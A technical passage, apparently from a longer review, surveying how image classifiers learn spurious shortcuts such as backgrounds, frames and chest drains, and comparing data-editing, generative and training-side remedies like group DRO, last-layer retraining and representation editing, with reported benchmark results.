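They first trained networks on backgrounds alone, blacking out the object or covering it with a piece of its surroundings. These networks classified about 40–50% of test images correctly, compared with 11% for guessing, whether or not the images contained the object.

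To measure how much ordinary models depend on the background, the researchers pasted each object onto a background from another image of the same class, and then onto one from a random class. Both versions contain cut-and-paste marks, so the difference in accuracy between them comes from the background. Accuracy was lower with random-class backgrounds, by 6–14 percentage points for models trained on all of ImageNet and by 13–22 points for models trained on the nine classes. For 87.5% of the objects, at least one background could make a model answer with the background's class.

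Training on random backgrounds reduced this dependence. The model was 17.3 points more accurate than a normally trained one when test backgrounds were random, and 22.3 points more accurate when each class was shown on backgrounds from one other class. Given only a background, it scored 15%, barely above chance. But it was less accurate on ordinary photographs, where the background is useful evidence.

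Xiao and colleagues also estimated that ordinarily trained models need the background to classify about 35% of the images correctly. They counted images that a model classified correctly in their original form but incorrectly when the object was on a random background. The estimate is probably too high, because a random background can suggest a wrong class as well as remove useful cues, and pasting itself lowers accuracy. In *Towards Robust Classification Model by Counterfactual and Invariant Data Generation*, Chang, Adam and Goldenberg (2021) trained a standard network on the same nine classes. It scored 82.0% on ordinary images, 71.0% with a different background of the same class and 51.5% with a random one. So 11 points of the 30.5-point drop occurred while the background still matched the class.

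### Background reliance in 2025 and 2026

In 2020, more accurate models were better both at exploiting backgrounds and at coping with changed ones. Newer tests show that models still rely on backgrounds. Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026), in *How Far Is Too Far?*, tested 35 models, from older networks such as ResNet-50 to CLIP, which learned from captioned images. They pasted objects onto 1,137 backgrounds and ranked the pairings by how closely trained classifiers relate the object's class to the background's original class. Accuracy was about 9–19 points lower on the least related backgrounds than on the most related ones. When they painted out the object without replacing it, six representative models still named its class in 13.3% of cases on average, out of 1,000 possible classes.

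The decline remained when the researchers controlled for the size and position of the object and, in a separate sample of 30,000 pictures, for visible seams around it. But for a minority of backgrounds, more often human surroundings than natural ones, accuracy was higher with less related objects.

Vision-language models show similar problems. *Seeing Beyond the Scene* (2025) tested CLIP on video frames that placed a person performing one action against the background of another. CLIP named the person's action in 4.3% of cases and the action that matched the background in 15.1%. SigLIP2, a newer model, had similar results. According to *Seeing without Looking* (2026), vision-language models often still assign high confidence to an object's presence after someone has removed it from the picture.

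Background can also help such models. In *Contextual inference from single objects in Vision-Language models* (2026), masking the background lowered the InternVL model's object recognition accuracy from 91% to 76%, but raised LLaVA's from 62% to 71%. Researchers still use the test images of Xiao and colleagues to compare new models. *LeVLJEPA* (2026) reports that its image encoder loses some accuracy on them, but less than the alternatives it was compared with.

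### Adding the artefact to every class

For a small artefact, the developer can leave the background unchanged and copy the artefact into other images. Mikołajczyk-Bareła and colleagues did this with skin photographs. They labelled artefacts in about 2,000 benign and 2,000 malignant images, and found black frames in 5.2% of the benign images and 26.1% of the malignant ones. During training, they added a frame to each image with probability p, varying its size and angle. They tested rulers in a separate experiment.

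If a share r of a class already has frames, the share after augmentation is r + (1 − r)p. With p = 0.5, frames appear in 52.6% of benign images and 63.0% of malignant ones. That makes them 1.2 times as common in malignant images as in benign ones, down from 5 times. A missing frame is still as informative as before, because augmentation reduces the frameless images in both classes by the same proportion. But frameless images become rarer, so relying on a missing frame helps the classifier less.

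To test the result, the researchers added frames or rulers to every test image and counted how many predictions changed. They also reported the F1 score, which combines sensitivity with the share of positive predictions that are correct. The table compares ordinary training with p = 0.5 for three types of network:

| Artefact and network | Predictions changed, before | Predictions changed, after | F1 on original images, before | F1 on original images, after |
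|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frame, DenseNet121 | 25.6% | 0.7% | 88.2% | 88.2% |
| Frame, EfficientNet-B2 | 6.7% | 4.1% | 86.6% | 79.1% |
| Frame, ViT | 66.6% | 2.1% | 88.9% | 90.2% |
| Ruler, DenseNet121 | 1.9% | 1.2% | 89.6% | 88.9% |
| Ruler, EfficientNet-B2 | 2.3% | 2.1% | 87.9% | 89.0% |
| Ruler, ViT | 2.5% | 0.5% | 88.9% | 80.3% |

The effect on frames was very large for two of the three networks. Rulers had misled the networks much less to begin with. F1 fell by 7.5 points in one case and 8.6 in another, though Mikołajczyk-Bareła and colleagues describe the increase in errors as negligible. A developer would have to try several values of p and check accuracy on unedited images each time.

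### Adding and removing whole objects

A developer has more ways to edit the images when the correlation is between two objects, because either object can be added or removed. *Finding and Fixing Spurious Patterns with Explanations* (Plumb, Ribeiro and Talwalkar, 2021) describes a classifier that recognised 86.6% of tennis rackets in pictures with people but only 41.2% in pictures without them. Hiding the people in pictures that showed both people and rackets changed the classifier's answer about the racket 63% of the time.

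Their method, SPIRE, uses outlines of the objects to create edited copies of the training images. It aims for a "balanced distribution" in which the share of images with a racket stays the same, and people appear in half the images with a racket and half of those without. An example with 200 images compares it with an earlier method that removes either the racket or the person at random:

| What the image shows | Original | Random removal | SPIRE |
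|---|---|---|---|
| Racket and person | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| Racket only | 10 | 55 | 90 |
| Person only | 10 | 55 | 90 |
| Neither | 90 | 110 | 90 |
| Share with a racket, if there is a person | 90% | 62% | 50% |
| Share with a racket, if there is no person | 10% | 33% | 50% |

Random removal weakens the correlation but doesn't eliminate it. SPIRE adds 80 new images to each of the two rare groups: 40 made by removing one object from pictures that had both, and 40 made by adding one object to pictures that had neither. Plumb and colleagues report that SPIRE worked better than earlier methods on COCO and also improved results on two other collections without retraining. They warn that too many edited images may reduce accuracy on natural ones, so they recommend moving towards balance but not necessarily reaching it.

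Chang and colleagues add a different kind of image, one in which the object is missing and the correct answer is "not this class". For each training image x with label y, they make a version x_bg, with the object replaced by background, and a version x_fg, with the object kept and the background altered. The model minimises

L = −log P(y | x) − log(1 − P(y | x_bg)) − log P(y | x_fg).

The second term penalises the model for predicting "waterbird" when only the lake is left. The third rewards it for classifying the bird correctly against a different background. On Waterbirds, this raised accuracy on mismatched backgrounds from 76.1% to 89.6%, while accuracy on matching backgrounds fell from 98.4% to 94.8%.

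The gain was much smaller on photographs from automatic wildlife cameras. At locations not in the training data, the best combination of the two edits raised the AUC from 0.702 to 0.723. Waterbirds images are made by pasting birds onto backgrounds, so results on them may overstate how well cut-and-paste methods work.

### Generating the missing images

Generative models can produce rare combinations without anyone having to find suitable objects and backgrounds. Yazdan Parast and colleagues start with images of common combinations and replace the object. For example, they mask a landbird in a forest and use a diffusion model to paint a waterbird in its place. They prompt the model with a new "word" for each class, which they train on a small set of examples.

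Many of the results are unusable, so the method filters them using the original, biased classifier. It discards an image if the classifier still gives the old class a high probability, which suggests that little has changed, or if the repainted region contributes too little to the score for the new class. For Waterbirds, the filter removed 924 of 2,412 generated images. Worst-group accuracy was 74.6% with ordinary training, 91.3% with the method but no filter, and 93.0% with the filter. In the CelebA hair-colour task, the method raised worst-group accuracy from 42.2% to 85.8%, but average accuracy fell from 96.0% to 87.3%. The method needs no group labels for training, but it uses them to choose its settings.

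Li, Nie and colleagues (2024), in *Focusing Image Generation to Mitigate Spurious Correlations*, use the classifier's mistakes to choose what to generate. They take training images that it misclassified, keep the region that a heatmap identifies as the cause of the error, and generate the rest of the image to fit the correct label. If a bed made the classifier mistake a dog for a cat, the method produces more dogs on beds. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose from 68.8% to 77.9%. The researchers note that the method has little effect on large datasets.

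In medical images, it may be difficult to describe the factor in words. Jin, Gerych and Ghassemi (2024), in *MaskMedPaint*, therefore protect the lesion with a mask and repaint everything around it in the style of the hospital or collection where the classifier will be used. They need only a limited number of unlabelled images from there. They tested this on skin photographs in which rulers were strongly linked to melanoma during training but not in the target images:

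| Training images | Accuracy on source images | Accuracy on target images |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.930 | 0.146 |
| Lesion only, with the rest masked out | 0.671 | 0.385 |
| Original plus repainted | 0.746 | 0.344 |

Repainting more than doubled accuracy on the target images. Masking out the surroundings, a form of removal, did slightly better, though the two methods' confidence intervals overlap. Both remained far below the 0.742 achieved by a classifier trained on a larger set with labelled artefacts. Repainting added rulers to 39.3% of the benign images and removed them from 46.9% of the malignant ones, which weakened the correlation. On chest X-rays from a second collection, repainting raised the AUC from 0.490 to 0.546, better than masking (0.459) but still close to guessing.

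Liang and colleagues deal with objects that interact, such as a skier and skis. Painting out only the skier leaves the skis floating in the air. Their method, DecoupleGen, fine-tunes a diffusion model separately on each photograph, so that the model learns a "word" for that photograph's background. It then regenerates the whole scene without the person, which lets the skis move to a plausible position. A segmentation network checks that the skis are there and the person is not.

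With 96,000 generated images, average precision for objects without their usual companion rose from 24.1% to 29.5%. For objects with their companion, it rose from 64.8% to 66.4%, whereas dropping images had lowered it. With 18,000 images, average precision for objects without their companion was 27.2% using DecoupleGen and 25.3% using ordinary inpainting. But the classifier did not clearly become less dependent on context. A score that compares its confidence with and without the companion improved for only 3 of 14 object classes and changed little for the others. Much of the gain may therefore come from generally better recognition.

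### Artefacts from pasting and generation

Pasted and generated images also contain traces of how they were made, such as a sharp edge around a pasted bird or an odd texture in a generated one.

The usual remedy is to spread the edit marks across the classes. Plumb and colleagues note that if grey boxes covered people only in pictures with a racket, every grey box would indicate a racket. SPIRE avoids this by ensuring that half of its edited images contain rackets and half do not, so an edit mark does not predict whether a racket is present. In the 200-image example, removals and additions are each split equally between the two classes, which applies the same balance condition to the artefact instead of the person.

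Equal numbers are not always possible. If people and rackets rarely appear together, SPIRE has to add objects to create images with rackets and remove objects to create images without them, so the type of edit predicts the label. Edits also become linked to the label when they cannot change it, as in telling a street from a runway. SPIRE then removes the object from every image that has it and adds it to every image that doesn't, so grey boxes end up as closely linked to the label as the object was.

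Chang and colleagues replaced a whole rectangle around the object when they edited the ImageNet photographs, to avoid leaving an object-shaped hole. Generated images can introduce new correlations. Liang and colleagues found that DecoupleGen made people less common beside several objects but put more wine glasses on dining tables, possibly because of patterns the diffusion model had learned from its training data.

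The best check is to test the model on unedited photographs that already break the correlation. Plumb and colleagues tested only on unedited photographs, so a model could not score better by recognising edits. This requires some photographs of rackets without people, or waterbirds on land, at least for testing.

### Dropping the images that teach the shortcut

It may also be possible to weaken a shortcut without creating images or knowing what the shortcut is. In *Severing Spurious Correlations with Data Pruning*, Mulchandani and Kim (2025) found that networks learn a spurious correlation mainly from a small number of difficult images. They drew a line through 100 images of one class in CIFAR-10. The network hardly used the line when these were the 100 images whose core features were easiest to learn, but relied on it heavily when they were the 100 hardest. In the second case, it often assigned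 images of another class to the first class if they contained the line.

As noted earlier, models tend towards a shortcut when the core features are noisy or hidden. Mulchandani and Kim therefore propose dropping a small set of the hardest images, which are the ones most likely to make the network rely on the factor. The other methods are meant to make the factor equally common in every class.

The approach is aimed particularly at weak correlations. One test involved telling men from women in CelebA, with glasses on 10% of the men in the training set and none of the women. Even this small share made the network much less accurate on women with glasses. Methods that look for the shortcut by checking which images a network learns first failed because most of the men had no glasses. NC State (2025), the researchers' university, says that dropping the images causes no significant adverse effects.

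Choosing the right images is hard. In the experiment with lines, the researchers measured how hard each image was before adding the line, which is impossible when the shortcut is already in the data. Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, found that widely used difficulty scores mostly reflect the shortcut instead of the core features. In Waterbirds, for example, a waterbird on land may look difficult only because its background is unusual, and dropping it would strengthen the correlation. They propose measuring the difficulty of core and spurious features separately and keeping informative images both with and without the correlation. They report better results than leading alternatives with as little as 10% of the original training data.

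## The case for changing the training instead of the images

Adding, dropping or editing images helps only against shortcuts that someone has found or that a scoring rule happens to detect. The argument for changing the training instead is that a large dataset will always contain other shortcuts, so the model has to be trained not to rely on them. *Spurious Features Everywhere* (2022) supports this with web photographs that show a suspected shortcut factor without the object it usually accompanies. Four ImageNet classifiers still assigned these photographs to the object's class, and an earlier search had missed some of the factors.

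Advocates add that nobody can cut out a factor spread through the whole image. *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation* (2025) reports that shortcuts based on noise patterns emerge in a network's early layers, while those based on small shapes emerge only in later ones. Its remedy leaves the noise in the images. A "teacher" network trains on a small set of images without the shortcut, and the main network then learns to match the teacher's intermediate layers. This worked better than matching only the teacher's final outputs.

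Training-side remedies differ mostly in what the developer must know about the shortcut:

| Method | What it changes | What the developer must know |
|---|---|---|
| Group DRO | The loss | The group of every training image |
| Last-layer retraining | The final layer | The group of every image in a small balanced set |
| Prevalence calibration | The scores | Whether the factor is present, in validation images and in every new image |
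| Latent-space shortcut detection | The final layer | Nothing beyond the class labels |
| Generative classifier | The type of model | Nothing beyond the class labels |
| Gradient reversal | The features | Whether the factor is present in every training image |
| Explanation penalty | The loss | A mask of the factor in each image |
| Representation editing | The features | Whether the factor is present, in some images |

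### Minimising the largest group loss

Group DRO, short for distributionally robust optimisation, trains on the worst-group loss instead of the average loss. Sagawa and colleagues look for the model θ that solves

min over θ of max over g of E[ℓ(θ; x, y) | g].

In the 95% example, if a wrong answer counts as a loss of 1, the background rule has a lower average loss than the bird rule (0.05 against 0.08), but its largest group loss is 1, compared with 0.08 for the bird rule. Mixing the two rules cannot bring the largest group loss below 0.08, because a model that follows the background for a share p of the images has a loss of p + 0.08(1 − p) on unusual backgrounds, which is smallest when p is 0.

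The training algorithm keeps a weight for each group. For each image, it multiplies the weight of the image's group by e^(η·loss), where η is a step size, and rescales the weights so that they add up to 1. It then updates the model in proportion to the group's weight. Suppose all four weights start at 0.25, η is 1 and the model uses the background rule. After one image from each group, each rare group has a weight of 0.37 and each common group 0.13. If the model does not change, the weights are 0.48 and 0.02 after three rounds, so the rare groups soon dominate the updates.

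Group DRO fails if the network can memorise its training images, because every group's loss then approaches zero, leaving no worst group to improve. When the network memorised the images, group DRO reached 76.9% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds and 41.1% on CelebA, where ordinary training also reached 41.1%. Sagawa and colleagues therefore kept the network from fitting the training set perfectly, either by stopping early or strongly penalising large weights. With the penalty, group DRO reached 84.6% on Waterbirds and 86.7% on CelebA, while ordinary training reached 21.3% and 37.8%.

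Models also generalise worse on small groups, so the researchers added C/√n to each group's loss, where n is the number of images in the group and C is a constant. This term is about eight times as large for the 56 waterbirds on land as for the 3,498 landbirds on land. The adjustment raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds to 90.5%, while average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%.

Much of the benefit comes from giving the groups equal weight. In a comparison with wider tuning, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 63.7% for ordinary training, 88.0% for sampling all groups equally often, and 91.4% for group DRO. Neither method helps when the correlation is perfect, because the rare groups then contain no training images.

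### Retraining only the last layer

The last layer of a classifier adds up the features that the earlier layers have computed, giving each a weight:

score = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + b.

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, argue that ordinary training learns good features and mainly gets these weights wrong. They trained a network on a version of Waterbirds with the usual 95% correlation. Its worst-group accuracy was 73.8% on ordinary test images but 93.7% when the birds were shown on plain grey. For a network trained with every bird on its usual background, the figures were 38.4% and 94%, so both networks could recognise the birds but gave the background too much weight.

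Deep Feature Reweighting trains a network normally on all the data and then discards its last layer. It fits a new last layer by logistic regression on the network's features for a small held-out set with equal numbers of images from each group. A penalty sets the weights of unhelpful features to zero. To use more of the data, the researchers repeated the fit on ten random balanced subsets and averaged the weights. Worst-group accuracy rose from 74.9% to 92.9% on Waterbirds and from 46.9% to 88.3% on CelebA, while average accuracy fell by about 4 points on both.

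Retraining the last layer can't recover a core feature that the network never learned. Kirichenko and colleagues tested this with images that showed a handwritten digit above a car or truck. When the digit matched the class in every training image, the retrained last layer could not reliably tell cars from trucks. In *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024) point out that a network can also discard useful information before its last layer. They retrain the classifier on selected features from all layers and report significant gains in worst-group accuracy on several benchmarks.

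Features that mix the lesion with the shortcut are a further problem. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, applied the method to skin photographs in which 46% of the benign training images, and none of the malignant ones, showed a coloured patch:

| Group | Ordinary training | Last layer retrained |
|---|---|---|
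| Benign, no patch | 94.3% | 77.7% |
| Benign, patch | 100% | 95.8% |
| Malignant, no patch | 64.4% | 85.8% |
| Malignant, patch | 65.0% | 98.6% |

The new layer gave zero weight to 96% of the features. Heatmaps showed that some of the remaining features responded only to the lesion. Others responded to the lesion in images without a patch but to the patch in images with one, and changing a feature's weight can't separate those two responses. No malignant image had a real patch, so the researchers pasted patches into some of them, including those used for retraining. The new layer may have learned to tell pasted patches from real ones, so its high accuracy on images with patches should be treated with caution.

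### Correcting the scores for each group

Another option is to leave the whole network unchanged and correct only its scores. *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (Kina and Petersen, 2026) starts from the fact that ordinary training tends to fit a model's scores to how common the disease is in each group. If most training patients with a chest drain have a pneumothorax, the model gives every patient with a drain a higher score.

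They recalculate the scores as if the disease were equally common with and without a drain. If r is the score, π the share of patients in the group with the disease and π* a common reference share, the new score is

r′ = (π*/π)·r / [(π*/π)·r + ((1 − π*)/(1 − π))·(1 − r)].

Suppose 75% of patients with a drain and 25% of those without one have the disease, and take π* = 0.5. The correction lowers a score of 0.75 to 0.5 for a patient with a drain, because 0.75 only matches the disease rate among patients with drains. It raises a score of 0.5 to 0.75 for a patient without a drain. In the experiments, Kina and Petersen fitted a separate correction curve for each group on validation images, weighted so that the disease was equally common in both groups.

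One study trained a pneumothorax detector on CheXpert X-rays selected so that 75% of pneumothorax cases had a drain. The first test set contained only images that fitted the shortcut. The second contained only exceptions, either patients with a pneumothorax but no drain or patients with a drain but no pneumothorax. The uncorrected detector had an AUC of 0.995 on the first set and 0.23 on the second, far worse than guessing. After correction, the AUC was 0.73 on both sets. Last-layer retraining reached 0.81 on the first and 0.45 on the second.

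A correction curve that rises steadily does not change the order of patients within a group. The improvement therefore comes from comparing patients with and without drains more fairly, which shows that the network had learned something about the disease as well as the drain. But the correction can go too far. With MedImageInsight, a medical model used without retraining its image encoder, it raised the AUC on exceptions from 0.64 to 0.89 but lowered the AUC on images that fitted the shortcut from 0.90 to 0.73. The CheXpert tests used only 100 images.

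The method also requires knowing whether each new patient has a drain. Kina and Petersen offer an alternative that needs this information only during training. It penalizes any difference between the average scores of patients with and without drains, calculated separately for diseased and healthy patients.

### Working without shortcut labels

In *ShortcutProbe* (2025), Zheng, Ye and Zhang look for shortcuts among a model's features. Their method takes held-out images that the model assigns to the same class, some correctly and some incorrectly. If the model classifies both a duck and a sparrow as "waterbird", the features of the two images may share something unrelated to the birds, such as water.

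The method has two steps:

1. It searches for a small set of directions in the model's features that is enough to produce the shared answer. A second term keeps the result close to the original features.
2. It retrains the last layer by minimising λ·L_images/L_shortcut. The numerator is the loss on the full features, and the denominator is the loss when the model sees only the suspected shortcut. The ratio falls when the model classifies images correctly but can no longer classify them from the shortcut alone.

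Worst-group accuracy rose from 80.3% to 90.8% on Waterbirds and from 45.6% to 83.4% on CelebA. On CheXpert, where the groups combined the diagnosis with race and sex, it rose from 22.0% to 75.0%, but average accuracy fell from 90.8% to 79.0%. The method clearly outperformed last-layer retraining with balanced classes, which also needs no group labels, on CelebA (83.4% against 72.2%), but barely did so on Waterbirds (90.8% against 90.3%).

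The method depends on informative mistakes. The model already classified most images from the Waterbirds training set correctly, so using them brought little improvement. A shared mistake can also come from a core feature. If a landbird looks like a duck, the directions that explain the mistake may describe the bird's shape.

A generative classifier avoids the search for shortcuts by learning what the images in each class look like. An ordinary classifier learns the probability of a label given an image, P(y | x). A generative classifier learns P(x | y) and then uses Bayes' rule,

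P(y | x) ∝ P(x | y)·P(y).

In *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025) use diffusion models as classifiers. They train a model to remove noise from images when given the class. To classify a new image, they add noise to it many times and choose the class label that lets the model remove the noise with the smallest error. An ordinary classifier has little left to learn once a shortcut, such as the lake behind a bird, gives confident answers, but a generative model still has to account for both the bird and the lake.

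They compared this approach with ordinary training and with three other remedies, none of which had information about the shortcut. The table gives accuracy in the worst group or, for the tissue slides, at a new hospital:

| Images | Ordinary training | Best other remedy | Generative classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 32.2% | 32.9% | 79.4% |
| CelebA | 50.5% | 68.9% | 69.4% |
| Tissue slides | 78.3% | 78.3% | 90.8% |
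| Satellite images | 27.5% | 31.8% | 35.8% |

All the models were trained from scratch, which partly explains why ordinary training did so much worse on Waterbirds than in studies that started with a network pretrained on ImageNet. The comparison also included last-layer retraining, but without group labels the researchers could only balance the classes. Its score of 31.6% on Waterbirds is therefore hard to compare with the 92.9% it reaches with group labels.

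Generative classifiers can still follow a shortcut. In the 95% example, a bird's appearance indicates the right class 92% of the time, so looking like a waterbird multiplies the odds of "waterbird" by 0.92/0.08 = 11.5. A land background multiplies the odds of "landbird" by 0.95/0.05 = 19. If the two clues are independent within each class, a generative classifier will classify a typical waterbird on land as a landbird. It would classify the bird correctly if appearance were 97% reliable, because appearance would then multiply the odds of "waterbird" by about 32, which is more than 19.

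Li and colleagues found the same pattern in simulated data. A simple generative classifier barely used the shortcut after only 16 training examples when the core feature was reliable, but it did worse than an ordinary classifier when the core feature was noisy. They conclude that neither type is always better. They also say that using generative classifiers takes an impractical amount of computation, since a diffusion model must process the image several times for every possible class.

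### Training features that hide the factor

Gradient reversal is meant to stop the network from representing the shortcut factor at all. *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation* (2014) introduced it to help a model trained on one collection of images work on another, and *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (2015) develops it further. The original aim was to learn features that don't indicate which collection an image came from, and the same method can be used to learn features that don't indicate whether an X-ray contains a drain.

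The network needs two output layers, or "heads", which use the same features. One predicts the diagnosis and the other predicts whether there is a drain. Both heads train to reduce their own errors. The diagnosis head's error signal also changes the earlier layers in the normal way, which makes the features more useful for diagnosis. But an extra layer multiplies the drain head's signal by −λ before it reaches the earlier layers, so the features become less useful for finding drains. The earlier layers therefore minimise

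L_diagnosis − λ·L_drain,

while the drain head minimises L_drain. The extra layer has no effect when the network makes a prediction.

As with removal, when the background and the type of bird are strongly correlated, hiding the background completely also hides part of the bird. It is better to hide the background within each class, so that waterbirds on land have the same features as waterbirds on water.

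Kina and Petersen included a class-aware adversarial method in their test on chest drains. It reached an AUC of 0.69 on images that fitted the shortcut and 0.68 on those that did not, slightly less than their own correction achieved. They object that such methods discard everything associated with the factor, including information that may help diagnosis. These methods also cannot work with a pretrained image encoder that the developer cannot retrain.

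### Penalising attention to marked pixels

An explanation penalty leaves the shortcut in the image but penalises the model for responding to it. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, cite a 2017 method by Ross and colleagues as an early example. A simple version minimises

L = ℓ(f(x), y) + λ·Σ Mₚ(∂s/∂xₚ)²,

where s is the model's score and Mₚ is 1 for pixels that belong to the factor and 0 elsewhere. For each training image, the method calculates how much the score would change if each pixel changed slightly. It squares the values inside the mask and adds them to the loss. If the model ignores the drain, the penalty is zero.

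The penalty avoids residue because nobody edits the image. But the developer still needs the same masks as for removal, and a mask cannot separate scanner noise from the anatomy beneath it. The penalty also measures only the effect of small changes, while a real drain changes many pixels by a large amount.

### Deleting the factor inside the model

Representation editing needs no masks because it removes the factor from the model's features. The simplest version looks for a single direction that represents the factor. A developer averages the features of images with water and of comparable images without it, and subtracts one average from the other. Scaling the difference to length 1 gives a direction v. The edited features are

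z′ = z − (z·v)v.

This works well if the water direction is perpendicular to the direction that separates the bird types. If water instead has the direction (0, 1) and the bird types differ along (0.6, 0.8), removing the water direction leaves only (0.6, 0), and the bird signal loses 40% of its strength.

In *Identifying and Disentangling Spurious Features in Pretrained Image Representations*, Darbinyan, Harutyunyan and colleagues (2023) knew the background of every Waterbirds training image and had an accurate mask of every bird. They used the masks to measure whether each feature in a pretrained network responded more to the bird or to the background. Keeping only the 100 features most focused on the bird raised worst-group accuracy from 60.2% to 67.7%, compared with 82.9% for a classifier trained on the same network's features with balanced backgrounds. In DINOv2, a newer network, selecting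 features this way made the results worse, probably because few of its features described only the bird or only the background.

The main objection to deletion inside the model is that a single feature can respond to both bird and water. Removing the water then damages the bird, just as removing a drain that crosses the edge of a lung damages the lung. The researchers did much better when they first recombined the features. They trained a linear model to sort the information into three parts, for the bird type, the background and everything else, with a penalty for overlap between the first two. Using only the bird part raised worst-group accuracy to 78.7%, and keeping its 20 main components raised it to 81.7%. But this required knowing the group of every training image, which is all the extra information that group DRO needs.

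A sparse autoencoder can separate mixed features with far fewer labels. It is a small network that rewrites a model's features as a larger set of units, only a few of which are active for any image, and then reconstructs the original features from them. Ahsan, Tawadros and colleagues, in *Weakly Supervised Shortcut Learning Mitigation Using Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), trained one without shortcut labels. They then used a small labelled set to find the 1% of units that correlated most strongly with the factor, set them to zero and passed the reconstructed features to the original last layer. The table compares the worst-group accuracy of this method and last-layer retraining with 25 and 200 labelled images per group:

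| Images and network | No remedy | Retrained, 25 | Units muted, 25 | Retrained, 200 | Units muted, 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin, ResNet-50 | 33.5% | 20.6% | 74.9% | 73.0% | 74.8% |
| Skin, AlexNet | 38.6% | 47.0% | 52.8% | 66.1% | 58.9% |
| Waterbirds, ResNet-50 | 67.9% | 78.4% | 83.3% | 83.4% | 83.6% |
| Waterbirds, AlexNet | 20.2% | 58.4% | 41.2% | 57.0% | 50.3% |

Muting units works clearly better than retraining in ResNet-50 when labels are scarce. With 200 labels per group, the two methods are nearly equal in ResNet-50, and retraining is better in AlexNet, an older network. Muting also works with labels from only one class, such as benign lesions with and without patches. In ResNet-50, using one class lowered worst-group accuracy by no more than 1.5 points.

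### Penalising reliance instead of deleting the factor

Fel and colleagues let the model keep information about the factor but penalise it for using that information. They find the direction v as above and add a penalty to the loss. In its simplest form, the penalty is

λ·E[(∇s(z)·v)²],

which measures how much the score s changes when the features move along v. This can settle a question that the training data leave open. If bird and background always agree, a model that gives them weights of (1, 0) fits the data as well as one with weights of (0, 1) or (0.5, 0.5). With v = (0, 1), the penalties before multiplying by λ are 0, 1 and 0.25, so training favours the model that uses only the bird.

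The researchers tested this on their own version of Waterbirds, with all 2,066 training birds on their usual background. They calculated the direction from 64 other birds, each shown on both water and land. A DINOv2 network reached 51.6% worst-group accuracy with ordinary training, and between 93% and 97.7% with different forms of the penalty on the last layer's features.

Penalizing a fixed direction was not enough, because the network began to represent the background along another one. The researchers therefore recalculated the direction every 100 training steps. Deleting the background from a middle layer with an erasure method called LEACE had a similar weakness. A simple linear test could then barely detect the background in that layer, but a more flexible test still detected it with an AUC above 0.98, and the linear test could detect it again two layers later.

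They also trained a classifier on 1,152 chest X-rays in which every patient with a pneumothorax had a drain and no other patient did. Its worst-group accuracy was 33.3%, compared with 56.0% for a classifier trained on balanced data. To find the shortcut without drain labels, they used the language model Claude Opus 5.5 to rate features from a sparse autoencoder by how likely they were to be spurious. The features it identified included drains, heart-monitor leads and text at the image borders. Penalising reliance on these features worked as well as or better than balanced training in several cases.

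The test set had only 25 patients per group, so one patient changes a group's accuracy by 4 percentage points. The search also depended indirectly on drain labels, because the directions came from 600 X-rays that the researchers had balanced by drain and diagnosis. A hospital whose records contain no exceptions to the shortcut could not assemble such a set.

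## Whether every shortcut factor can be found and removed

Removing a shortcut factor requires knowing that it exists, finding it in each image, and separating it from the core feature, all within budget. The source tag on the horse photographs was easy to deal with once researchers had noticed it. Other factors are harder because they go unnoticed, have no specific location, such as scanner noise, or overlap the core feature, such as ink across a mole. Sometimes the factor is obvious, but there are too many images to mark by hand.

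### Searching for unknown factors

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues describe several ways to find kinds of images on which a model does badly. An expert can list every kind of case that matters before testing and label the test images to match. This finds only the cases the expert thought of, and new treatments soon make the list out of date. An expert can also look for patterns in the model's mistakes, which is how a radiologist noticed that the missed pneumothorax cases often had no chest drain. But the expert may never notice a rare pattern.

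An algorithm can help by sorting the test images into clusters according to the network's own features. When the researchers tried this on the pneumothorax cases, 17% of the images in a cluster with many errors showed a drain, compared with 84% in a cluster with few errors, so a radiologist comparing the two would probably have noticed the drain. It was little help on X-rays of bones and joints. Metal hardware, which made abnormal images much easier to classify, appeared in 29% of the images in one cluster and 26% in the other.

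For everyday photographs, an object detector can draw up a list of suspects. Yang, Nushi and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Multi-modal Models during Fine-tuning*, used one that searches for objects by name. For each object s in the pictures of a class, they calculate

δ(s) = accuracy on images with s − accuracy on images without s.

A large gap suggests that the classifier relies on s. In ImageNet, for example, babies often appear with pacifiers, and a classifier is worse at recognising a pacifier without a baby. But a classifier may also do worse on taxis that aren't yellow, and yellow is arguably part of what a taxi looks like. Someone who knows the subject therefore has to judge whether each suspected factor is really a shortcut. The detector also works from a list of object names, so it cannot detect shortcuts such as glare or scanner noise.

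### Thirteen hours of searching in ImageNet

*Spurious Features Everywhere* describes a search of all 1,000 ImageNet classes for "harmful" factors, meaning those that can trigger a class when the object itself is absent. The search needed little human work. A bird feeder is one such factor, because the classifiers labelled pictures of empty feeders, and even of bees on a feeder, as "hummingbird".

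The researchers took the weighted features that the last layer adds up into a class's score, for all the training images of that class, and applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which the images differ most. The score can then be written as

score = α₁ + α₂ + … + constant,

where each α is the contribution of one direction. For hummingbirds, one direction responded to the bird feeder, which is visible in 15% of the training images.

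To see what a direction represents, the researchers started with a plain grey image and altered it, within a limit, to make α as large as possible. If the resulting image shows a feeder and no bird, and the network still classifies it as a hummingbird with high confidence, the feeder is probably a harmful factor. One researcher then reviewed ten directions per class, using the generated image for each, the five training photographs that activated it most, and heatmaps. This took about 45 seconds per class, or 13 hours in all. After a second person checked the choices, 322 factors remained, in 233 classes.

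The researchers did not go on to clean the data. They considered discarding the training images that contained each factor, or giving them less weight, but someone would first have had to relabel the images of every affected class. Sorting the images by α would have made this faster, but they judged that it would still take too much manual work. Editing the pixels would also have required outlining the factor.

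They changed the trained classifier instead. Their method, SpuFix, cancels any positive contribution from the directions marked as spurious:

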